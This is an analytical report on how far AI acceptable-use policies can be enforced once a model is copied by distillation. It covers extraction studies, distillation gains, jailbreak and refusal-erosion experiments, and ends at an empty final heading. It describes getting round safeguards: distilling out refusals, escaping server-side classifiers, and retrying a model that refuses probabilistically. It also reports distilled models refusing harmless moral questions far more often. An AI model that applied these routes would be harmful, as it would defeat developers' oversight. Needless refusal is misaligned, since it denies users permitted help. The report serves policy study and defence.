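# How enforceable acceptable-use policies are once a model's behaviour can be copied by distillation

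## What an acceptable-use policy restricts and what distillation copies

An acceptable-use policy is a developer's published list of conditions on what customers may do with an AI model and its outputs. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, usually run their models on servers and sell access rather than handing over the models themselves. Customers use the models through a chat product or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests, and must accept the conditions before they get access. According to *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a comparison of the terms of six generative AI services, customers are also solely responsible for outputs that break the provider's rules and can lose their accounts over them.

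Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires similar abilities. In this report, a distiller is a person or company that does this without permission from the teacher's developer. A later user is anyone who uses the student without having a contract with that developer.

An acceptable-use policy is an agreement between a developer and its customers, so it doesn't bind someone who uses only a model distilled from the developer's. The developer can forbid weapons work on its own service, but a stranger can still do that work on the distilled model. How much of the policy remains effective depends on what distillation copies and on what "enforceable" means.

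### What the conditions forbid

Some conditions are use restrictions, which forbid a purpose no matter who pursues it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a longer weapons list and also bans tracking people without their consent through their location, biometrics or communications. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, dates the current version of Anthropic's policy to 12 November 2026. OpenAI can approve exceptions for national security work case by case, and Anthropic can tailor its restrictions for certain government customers.

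Developers do not all forbid the same things. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had in place in November 2025. All five banned illegal activity, which covers some weapons work, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had separate categories for weapons and for surveillance and criminal justice.

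A no-competing-model clause forbids something narrower, the use of a model's outputs to train a rival. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users, forbid them to "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI." The November usage policies go much further. They cover labels, scores, rankings and rewards as well as answers, and they apply even to a customer who prepares such material for someone else and never trains a model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use the service to train competing models, whereas its usage policy forbids training any AI model on outputs without authorisation. The difference matters for a shop that uses Claude's answers to train a small program for sorting its email, because that program is an AI model but hardly competes with Claude.

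The remaining conditions limit who may buy, or from where. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic extended its regional ban to firms "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions", wherever they operate, and gave China as its example. OpenAI also restricts access by region, and warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that it may block or suspend accounts that connect from a country it does not serve.

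Acceptable-use policies restrict what customers may do, with rules such as a weapons ban, and who may be a customer, with rules such as regional limits. Both kinds of rule work only while people have to go to the developer for the capability. The clause against building competing models is meant to preserve that dependence. Its older wording is plainly commercial, but OpenAI now also justifies it on safety grounds, because training on its outputs can transfer capabilities without the accompanying safeguards.

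### How a developer enforces a policy on its own service

The developer begins enforcing an acceptable-use policy in training, by teaching the model to decline certain requests. This refusal behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, along with everything else it has learned.

The developer runs classifiers alongside the model, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block some of them. Anthropic describes such "real-time safeguards" and lets customers in fields such as security research and the life sciences apply for adjusted ones. Because the classifiers are not part of the model, the developer can offer the same model to different accounts with different restrictions.

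Anthropic can also act against a customer's account. It may warn the customer, slow down or limit the account, suspend it or close it. Under its commercial terms, it can also suspend a business because one of that business's users broke the rules, and it can ask customers for information to verify who they are and what they are doing. These decisions rest on logs of who sent each request, the network address it came from, how the customer pays, and the number and subject of the customer's requests. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, says developers can see nearly all such signals on their own APIs. When a customer reaches the model through a cloud company instead, the developer may see little or nothing.

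Of these controls, only refusals are part of the model's behaviour. Classifiers, bans and logs stay on the servers of the developer or its cloud partner, and they work because every request has to pass through those servers. OpenAI made a similar argument in February 2026 in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, where it contrasted its arrangement with deployments that rely mainly on a usage policy. It called its limits "more enforceable here because deployment is limited to cloud-only", with OpenAI running and updating the classifiers and keeping its own cleared staff involved. OpenAI was defending its contract against comparison with a competitor's, so the claim deserves some caution. But the engineering point seems right, because a developer cannot update a filter on a machine it does not control.

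### How distillation works

Developers routinely use distillation. According to *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, Bucilua and colleagues introduced the technique in 2006 to compress large models into smaller ones, and Hinton and colleagues recast it in 2015 as training a student model to match a teacher model's output probabilities. At every step, the teacher assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A developer that distils its own model can train the student on all of these probabilities, but an outsider who buys access to a proprietary model normally sees only the text.

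The text is enough. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, set out the standard procedure for this case before proposing a refinement of it. The distiller collects a set of prompts, sends each one to the teacher and records the answer. It then takes an existing model as the student and adjusts that model's weights until the recorded answers become likely. "Likely" has an exact meaning here. Training makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

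$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{\text{student}}(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{prompt}_i)$$

The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the student would produce the teacher's *i*-th answer given the *i*-th prompt. (Chen and colleagues take an average where this formula takes a sum, which does not change where the minimum lies.) Since a language model writes one token at a time, the logarithm for a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. If the student assigns a probability of 0.01 to the teacher's next token, that token adds about 4.6 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds about 0.7. As training repeats this over millions of tokens, the student comes to write much as the teacher wrote on prompts of that kind.

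*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable, the training target is just the single token the teacher chose. Distillation then becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the same process developers use to train models on example answers written by people.

The formula contains only prompts, answers and the student. It does not include the teacher's weights, so securing those weights against theft does not help against distillation, as CNAS notes. It does not include the classifiers either. If a classifier blocks an answer, that answer is missing from the record, and the student learns nothing about why the developer blocked it. A refusal, however, is itself an answer, so if the distiller records refusals and trains on them, the student will tend to learn them. If the distiller asks only about mathematics and programming, there may be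 hardly any refusals to record.

Developers tend to expect distilled models to lose safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes illicitly distilled models as unlikely to keep the original safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for the largest developers, warns that distillers can copy capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". It puts this more strongly for coding, stating that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn little or nothing of their teachers' safety training. Neither document provides measurements to support these claims.

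A known weakness of imitating answers is that the student continues the teacher's text during training but must continue its own in use, so its early mistakes compound. Chen and colleagues address this by also showing the student its own earlier answers as examples of what to avoid. A teacher can also grade the student's attempts or clean its training data, and CNAS counts both as forms of distillation. This is presumably why OpenAI's newer clause mentions scores and rewards.

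All of these techniques have legitimate uses. Anthropic says in the same post that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes the French company Mistral doing so, and reports that in the first phase of training a smaller teacher produced a better student than a stronger one did. OpenAI has offered customers tools for distilling its models. Unauthorised distillation uses the same arithmetic and differs only in that the model's owner has not permitted it.

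### One copy and three parties

Suppose a developer sells access to a capable model under a policy that forbids weapons design, forbids training rival models, and excludes customers from some countries. A software company in a permitted country (the distiller) accepts the terms and sends the model a few hundred thousand engineering questions. It trains its own model (the student) on the answers and publishes the weights for anyone to download. A drone manufacturer in an excluded country (the later user) downloads the student and asks it for targeting software.

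Before the model was distilled, the manufacturer would have needed an account with the developer, and the regional limit would have barred it from opening one. If it had hidden its location to get an account, it would have had to accept the weapons ban, and it would then have faced the model's refusals, the classifiers and the risk of losing the account. With the distilled student, it faces only whatever refusals the student happened to learn.

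| Condition in the developer's policy | Before copying | Distiller, after copying | Later user, after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapons design | Binds every customer on the developer's service | Binds the distiller on that service, but not in its work with the student | Does not bind |
| No training of rival models | Binds every customer | The distiller has broken it, and closing the account does not undo that | Does not bind |
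| No customers from excluded countries | Keeps the manufacturer out | Does not limit whom the distiller supplies | Does not bind |

The middle entry in the weapons row follows from how OpenAI and Anthropic word their weapons bans, as limits on using *their* services. A distiller that designs weapons with its own student is not using the teacher's service at that moment, so it seems to breach the no-competing-model clause but not the weapons ban. If the most serious misuse in the example reached an arbitrator or a judge at all, it would be as a complaint about competition.

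The distiller may attach its own conditions, and if it keeps the student on its servers, it can also filter requests and ban users. But its rules might be looser than the developer's, and it may not want to enforce them. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer filter requests or ban users who run their own copies. Other companies can then distil the student, and each generation of copies puts another party between the developer and the people using its model's abilities.

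The distiller in this example accepted the terms, but distillers in real cases may not have. A company that bought a file of answers recorded from somebody else's account might have promised the developer nothing, and whether any clause could bind it is a question of contract law.

### Three senses of "enforceable"

A condition can be enforceable in three senses. Someone may be able to prevent a breach, so that the attempt fails or yields too little to be useful. Someone may be able to prove the breach afterwards, with evidence that would satisfy a court, a regulator or another outsider. Or someone may be able to impose consequences serious enough to deter it. A condition is often enforceable in one of these senses but not another. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to campaigns by three Chinese laboratories. It was confident about who was responsible,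 but it had already sent most of the answers.

A developer can at least partly prevent distillation because the distiller needs answers from the teacher model, which runs on servers where the developer can check identities, cap requests or close accounts. A ban stops further answers, but the distiller keeps those already collected. Logs alone don't prove distillation. They can show that an account asked many suspicious questions, but the training happens on machines the developer never sees, so the developer still has to connect the answers to a particular student model. Losing an account is a serious penalty for a business built on the teacher but a trivial one for a distiller that has finished collecting answers. Any heavier penalty has to come from a contract claim or a government.

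The developer has much less power to enforce its policy against the later user. The later user's requests don't pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can't block them. The only preventive measure left is the student's inherited refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can train the student further, which may weaken them. The developer might show that the student is a copy of its model, but it has no record of what the later user asked. The later user also never agreed to the policy, so there is no breach to prove. In the case of the drone manufacturer, the developer has no account to close and no promise on which to sue. Only a state whose laws reach the manufacturer, or the distiller if it still controls access to the copy, could penalize the manufacturer for its conduct.

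## Measuring how much capability a copy acquires

The drone manufacturer in the example above escapes the developer's policy only to the extent that the student model can do the work. If the student writes poor targeting software, the policy is still nearly as effective as before. Judging whether a policy still works therefore requires knowing how good the copy is, and the usual measures often disagree.

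### Capability, fidelity and parameters

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, set out definitions that researchers still use. They wrote about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and separated two goals. Capability (their word is accuracy) is the chance that the copy gives the right answer. Fidelity is the chance that it gives the teacher's answer, right or wrong:

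$$\text{capability} = \Pr[\,\text{copy}(x) = \text{correct answer}(x)\,]$$

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr[\,\text{copy}(x) = \text{teacher}(x)\,]$$

Here *x* is an input drawn from a collection the tester chooses. Suppose a teacher gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A student that also gets 90 right, but misses a different ten, has the same capability but agrees with the teacher on only 80 questions. A student that copies all the teacher's answers, including the mistakes, has perfect fidelity but cannot score above 90. Capability and fidelity therefore conflict as goals unless the teacher is perfect. For models that write text, exact agreement is too strict a test, so researchers usually score how similar the two answers are.

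A copier might also want the teacher's weights. Jagielski and colleagues point out that queries alone can't identify these exactly, because different sets of weights can produce identical behaviour. In a common type of network, for example, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out doesn't change the output. At best, a copier can get a network that gives the same output as the teacher on every input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that for some networks even this takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's width. They also show that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case, even with access to both sets of weights.

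The right measure depends on the condition the developer wants to enforce. For a ban on weapons work, the relevant measure is capability, since a student that designs a good weapon does the same harm whether or not it imitates the original model's style. A developer trying to prove that someone copied its model needs to measure fidelity, or how closely the student's answers match the original's. Shared mistakes are especially useful evidence, because any two good models will agree on most correct answers.

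A capability score also says little about what came from the teacher, since the student could already do many things before distillation. A fairer figure is the share of the gap that distillation closed:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{student after} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}$$

If a student model's score rises from 50 to 70 and the teacher scores 80, distillation has closed two thirds of the gap. Ideally, the baseline of 50 would be the score the same student could have reached with the same effort spent on another kind of training. Few experiments report the baseline, the distilled student's score and the teacher's score.

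### From exact copies to imitations of style

The earliest attacks on commercial services did well on every measure because the models were tiny. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's prediction services, then copied them through the public interface. One Amazon model took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy, and the largest BigML model they report took 4,013 queries. The copies matched the originals on every input tested. The Amazon models were logistic regressions, which turn *d* input numbers into a probability using *d* + 1 coefficients. Each returned probability gives one equation, so about *d* + 1 answers are enough to solve for the coefficients. When the researchers assumed a service that returned only labels, they needed up to 100 times as many queries, but their copies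 still agreed with the targets on more than 99 percent of inputs for several model types.

Language models have far too many weights to be copied this way, so copiers turned to training. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied models built on BERT, Google's public language model, by training their own BERT on the models' answers. In classifying sentences as positive or negative, a copy that cost about $62 in queries scored 91.4 percent against the original's 93.1. On a question-answering test, a copy scored 86.1 against 90.6, even though its training questions were nonsense made by shuffling words from Wikipedia passages. Ten times as many queries raised the question-answering score to 89.4 but did not improve the sentiment score.

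Fidelity was much worse, which matters for proving copying. On ordinary test questions, the question-answering copy's agreement with its teacher was 86.6 on a 100-point scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Krishna and colleagues also trained five models on the original data, changing only the random starting point, and these agreed with one another more closely, at 90.4. On the shuffled questions, agreement fell to 59.2 for the copy and 53.0 for the independent models, too small a gap to be strong evidence of copying. Training on answers seems to fall short of full fidelity even in generous conditions. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copier had all the training data and settings, and the best copy still matched the target only 93.4 percent of the time.

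In 2023 the targets became general-purpose chatbots. Stanford's Alpaca and several similar projects trained Meta's LLaMA model on answers from OpenAI's models, and early results suggested that the copies nearly matched the originals at very little cost. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which people had posted online. Paid raters judged about 70 percent of the best imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

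The raters were mostly responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA before imitation training also used one 13 percent of the time, and the fully trained imitator did 81 percent of the time. ChatGPT itself, asked a second time, used a list again 83 percent of the time. By the formula above, imitation closed 97 percent of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT. But it lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

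Narrow imitation did much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples that resembled the test, its score rose from 20 to 27, closing 64 percent of the gap to ChatGPT. They concluded that a small amount of fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has, so the quality of the base model limits what imitation can achieve. They acknowledged that better ways of collecting data, or using the teacher to grade answers, might change the result.

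Other researchers still tried to recover parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of models that OpenAI was selling at the time. This layer multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix to produce a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*, so the scores can vary in only *h* independent directions. An attacker who collects enough scores can therefore work out *h* and, up to a change of coordinates, the matrix. Recovering the matrix of two small OpenAI models cost less than $20, and the researchers estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

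In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, whose dimensions are public, that layer has about 131 million weights, or roughly 2 percent of the total. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) examined the next layer down and concluded that the outputs reveal too little to recover it, a limit that a better method would not remove. Recovering parameters through queries is therefore a minor threat to a developer's policy compared with training on the model's answers.

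### What changed with reasoning models

The finding that imitators mostly copied style was about models that answered immediately. Reasoning models first write out a long reasoning trace, and a student can train on the trace as well as the answer. The clearest published measurement is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which gives the results of distilling the Chinese developer DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1, into six smaller ones. The students were existing Qwen and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek only fine-tuned them on 800,000 samples generated with R1.

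DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning instead of distillation, a comparison that most such work lacks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. Training ran for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science. The last column below applies the earlier formula, using the reinforcement-learning model's score as the "before" score.

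| Test | Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | Qwen 32B, distilled | R1 (teacher) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 78% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 43% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 | 66% |

These gains are large even against a demanding alternative, and would presumably be larger against the untouched base model. As a rough comparison, an earlier 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made for mathematics scored 7.9 percent on AIME 2024 with its maker's own fine-tuning and 22.3 percent after DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, while the distilled 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5 percent.

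The gains were uneven. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 on AIME 2024, about three times the 9.3 scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o. But it scored below GPT-4o on the science test (33.8 against 49.9) and on programming (16.9 against 32.9). A small model can apparently learn to work through competition problems without learning the facts a science exam requires.

This is broadly consistent with the 2023 findings. R1's students improved most on mathematics and programming, which R1's own training had emphasised, so this was closer to Gudibande and colleagues' narrow imitation than to their attempt to copy everything. The students also started from stronger base models and trained on more data, over five times the largest 2023 dataset if the 800,000 samples averaged even 1,000 tokens each. But narrow imitation, which in 2023 had improved answers to trivia questions, could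 by 2025 give a student most of a leading model's mathematical ability.

An outsider may do worse than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek owned the teacher model, could choose the best samples and trained on full reasoning traces, which other developers often hide or summarise. Its figures are a better guide to what distillation can achieve under good conditions than to what any particular distiller achieved.

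### Six methods on the same pair of models

Distillation methods are hard to compare because papers tend to use different models, questions and query budgets. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) held these fixed. The teacher was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and the student was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which received only the teacher's text. They started from a pool of 100,000 prompts, four fifths of them real chatbot requests and the rest questions from public datasets. In the main comparison, each method had 1,000 queries.

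The simplest method, SeqKD, is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. SODA, which Chen and colleagues proposed, adds the student's own answers as examples to avoid. LoRD also compares the teacher's answers with several attempts by the student. GAD trains a second network to tell the two models' answers apart and uses its output to train the student. Model Leeching puts questions into templates and keeps only the final answers. QEDKS generates its own questions and follow-ups.

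Liu and colleagues measured capability as average accuracy on six public tests covering science, general knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. They measured fidelity by comparing the student's and teacher's responses to 3,000 open-ended prompts, using an automatic similarity score on which higher means closer. They also recorded how much of each response repeated itself, with 0 meaning no repetition. They varied the query budget for four of the six methods.

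| Method | Accuracy, 100 queries | Accuracy, 1,000 queries | Accuracy, 10,000 queries | Fidelity, 1,000 queries | Repetition, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | – | 57.41% | – | 0.289 | 0.188 |
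| GAD | – | 55.80% | – | 0.148 | 0.563 |

The methods rank differently on capability and fidelity, as the definitions allow. Model Leeching nearly ties for the best accuracy but has the lowest fidelity, probably because its student is trained on bare answers, which contain no examples of how the teacher writes. QEDKS has the highest fidelity but only middling accuracy. Scores also vary widely between tests, which the averages don't show. Of the six, GAD scored highest on arithmetic (86 percent) and lowest on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (35 percent).

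Increasing the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 raised SODA's accuracy by about half a point, barely changed SeqKD's, and lowered that of the other two methods. The SeqKD student wrote least like the teacher at 10,000 queries, where its fidelity had dropped from 0.343 to 0.139 and its repetition had almost quadrupled.

Liu and colleagues give no accuracy score for the teacher or for the student before training, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap between them any method closed. Their settings suggest that it may have been almost none. With 100 queries, SeqKD adjusted the student's weights only three or four times, which can't have changed it much, yet the student scored 60.70. Llama 3.1 could presumably have achieved most of that score before distillation, because its makers had already trained it to follow instructions and it comes from the same family as the teacher. It would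 therefore be a mistake to conclude from these results that distillation hardly works.

The small differences between methods also deserve little weight. Elsewhere in the paper, SeqKD scored 58.29, nearly three points below its score in the table, with what appear to be the same two models and the same 1,000 queries. With a different pair, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student that had not learned to follow instructions, QEDKS scored much higher than SeqKD, 63.3 against 57.6.

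The benchmark shows that counting a suspect's queries is a poor way to estimate what it gained, and that a student that sounds nothing like the teacher may still have learned from it. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how far a well-funded distiller could get with a frontier model. DeepSeek used 800 times as many samples for its students as the experiment did, and the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 involved 16,000 times as many exchanges. Those campaigns also targeted skills such as tool use and long programming tasks, which multiple-choice tests and school arithmetic don't measure.

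### How much distillation explains about Chinese models

US agencies have called distillation the core of Chinese developers' strategy. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) recounts how two senior officials went further in July 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection. These are accusations that copying took place, and they don't establish how much it improved the resulting models.

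Fedasiuk thinks Chinese laboratories gain less capability from distillation than Washington believes. He accepts that it helps them get reasoning behaviour started, but he attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and describes Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating agents as homegrown. In his view, stopping unauthorised distillation would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress."

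DeepSeek's paper contains evidence for this position. Before R1, the company trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using rules to check its answers and no teacher model for it to imitate. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, nearly as high as R1's. However, the base model may have already absorbed reasoning from American models, as DeepSeek partly concedes. It says the base model's training data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI models. It denies deliberately including OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of that training. This statement covers only the base model's data, so it doesn't establish what DeepSeek used in later stages.

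DeepSeek also offers a control, using the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model mentioned earlier. That model came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so it can't have learned from the OpenAI model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning still raised its AIME score well above that of the version its maker had fine-tuned, which is decent evidence that the method works without another model's reasoning to learn from. But its score of 22.3 percent was far below R1-Zero's 77.9 percent, and the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from R1-Zero's far larger base model and how much from that model's training data.

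Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* makes the opposing case that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone." Its main evidence is the scale of the campaigns against American developers and the gap in computing power between the two countries. It cites estimates that the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 percent, yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023. The article cites the Brookings Institution's view that large-scale distillation may be part of what makes up for the missing computing power.

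The mismatch hints at distillation, but better training methods could also explain it. So could computing power that the national figures miss, and the same article reports that Chinese laboratories have rented capacity abroad and that US officials believe DeepSeek used smuggled chips. It also concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much capability any one campaign produced.

The two sides disagree less than their official rhetoric suggests, since both treat distillation as one cause among several. The best reason to think it could be a large cause comes from the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from its own stronger one. DeepSeek's researchers found that distilling a strong model into a smaller one beat reinforcement learning on every test they compared. They warned that small models trained by reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still fall short, but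 added that advancing beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Gudibande and colleagues regarded the teacher's ability as roughly the limit of what its imitators could reach. On that view, distillation is a good explanation for how a laboratory stays only a few months behind, but it does little to explain anything the laboratory does first.

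Copying can also be hard to separate from a firm's own training. According to Just Security, DeepSeek's campaign in effect used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. A model trained that way would get some of its capability from Claude without imitating Claude's text. Measuring how much would require training the same model twice, with and without the teacher's help, and only the distiller has the materials to do that. The teacher's developer can test its own model and the finished student, but it lacks a baseline score for the student without that help. A developer or government that wants to penalise such a campaign will therefore find it easier to prove the distiller's actions than the resulting gain in capability.

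## Checking which restrictions carry over to the copy

A student model can learn to design a guidance system without learning to refuse requests for one. Someone checking how much of a weapons ban carries over to the copy therefore needs to know how often the student refuses, who (if anyone) screens the requests it receives, and what its licence forbids.

### Refusal rates before and after distillation

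A jailbreak is a request worded to get around a model's refusals. Researchers often report the share of jailbreaks that succeed, and a lower share means a safer model. As with capability, a fair test needs scores for the teacher and for the student before and after distillation, because many students start as published chat models that already refuse some requests.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports how often the teacher fulfilled jailbreaks, and how often the students did before and after distillation. The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, fulfilled only 3.1 percent. The researchers trained smaller open models on its responses to make them safer in several languages, but the models then fulfilled more jailbreaks. The rate for Google's Gemma-2-2B rose from 5.0 percent to an average of 19.73 percent over repeated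 training runs, widening its gap with the teacher from 1.9 to 16.6 percentage points. Gemma's rate hardly varied between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. The result for Meta's Llama-3-8B was much weaker, a rise from 12.5 to 13.9 percent. Students did become safer in a few narrow settings, but only by about 5 to 10 prompts each.

That experiment tried to transfer safety, but most distillers have other goals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) is closer to their situation because it trained student models only on harmless tasks. Across several model families, the students got better at the tasks but also became more likely to comply with harmful requests. The prompt template, the standard text wrapped around each request during training, made this worse. The students already had the refusals that weakened, so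 distillation can erode the restrictions set by the student's original maker as well as fail to transfer the teacher's.

Both experiments used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The prompt-template researchers expect the same problem when a distiller trains every weight, but say its size may differ. A well-funded laboratory would probably train every weight, so these figures are a poor estimate of how much safety its student would lose.

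Results are more mixed for models distilled from reasoning models. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared their average results with those of ordinary instruction-tuned models.

| Behaviour | Instruction-tuned models | Models distilled from a reasoning teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless moral questions | 0.52% | 32.00% |
| Gave stereotyped answers to ordinary prompts | 4.91% | 10.50% |
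| Leaked private information when examples in the prompt encouraged it | 96.53% | 49.70% |
| Leaked private information when examples in the prompt discouraged it | 22.36% | 5.12% |

The distilled models refused about 60 times as many harmless moral questions, gave stereotyped answers twice as often, and protected private information much better. A tester who only counted refusals would think them very cautious. Each use restriction needs its own test, because a distilled model that protects private information may still help with weapons.

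A stronger teacher does not reliably produce a safer student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compared students trained on the reasoning of different teachers and found that their safety did not rise in proportion to the teacher's size or ability. It also found that a student which gives an unsafe answer will often give a safer one if asked again. This helps a developer that wants to select the safer answers, but it also means that the student's refusals are partly a matter of chance. If a model refuses a request nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Those ten attempts would appear in the logs of the teacher's own service, but they might not be logged if someone else runs the student.

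### Why the recorded answers matter

The distiller's choice of prompts explains much of this. The training loss given earlier is a sum over recorded answers, and it splits into two parts:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{ordinary prompts}} \log p_{\text{student}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) \; - \sum_{\text{harmful prompts}} \log p_{\text{student}}(\text{refusal} \mid \text{prompt})$$

This assumes the teacher answers every ordinary prompt and refuses every harmful one. If the distiller never sends a harmful prompt, the second sum is empty, so training doesn't penalise the student for answering a request it used to refuse. The student uses the same weights to refuse requests and to write code, so changes that improve its code can damage its refusals, and nothing in the training corrects this.

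Most of the campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 targeted skills such as programming, but Anthropic says DeepSeek also asked Claude for "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude to teach its models DeepSeek's own restrictions. A distiller chooses which prompts to record, so it can leave out the teacher's restrictions and have the teacher write examples of different ones.

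The o1-mini experiment shows that putting safe answers in the data is not enough. The students may have learned o1-mini's phrasing better than they learned when it refuses, but this is only a guess.

Distillation can transfer refusals, at least when the people doing it want that result and build the teacher for the purpose. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a teacher steered so strongly towards refusal that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. In all four models tested, the students trained with it acquired its safety features but did not start refusing harmless requests. Someone copying a commercial model for its programming skill is not trying to transfer refusals and is not using a teacher built to do so.

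### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Checking the recorded answers for refusals might still miss behaviour that carries over to the student. In 2025 researchers found that a student can pick up a teacher's altered behaviour from training data unrelated to that behaviour, an effect they called subliminal learning. If the effect were general, a student trained only on Claude's mathematics might inherit some of Claude's caution, and a student of an unsafe model might become unsafe even after someone had removed every harmful sentence from the data.

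The 2025 work showed that the transfer happens, but not how it grows as the teacher becomes less safe. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) examines this. Its design relies on earlier evidence that researchers can weaken a model's refusals by a chosen amount without retraining it, which lets them produce teachers at several levels of safety and compare the students.

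For commercial models, the effect probably offers little protection. In the original experiments, it appeared when teacher and student started from the same base model, and generally not when they started from different ones, probably because the faint patterns carrying the trait depend on the particular weights that produced them. An outsider distilling Claude or ChatGPT has to start from another company's base model, so the teacher's caution is unlikely to pass to the student this way. The effect is more dangerous when a distiller publishes an unsafe student built on a public base model. Other people can then train that same base model on the student's outputs, and filtering those outputs might not keep the unsafe behaviour out.

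### Safeguards that stay on the server

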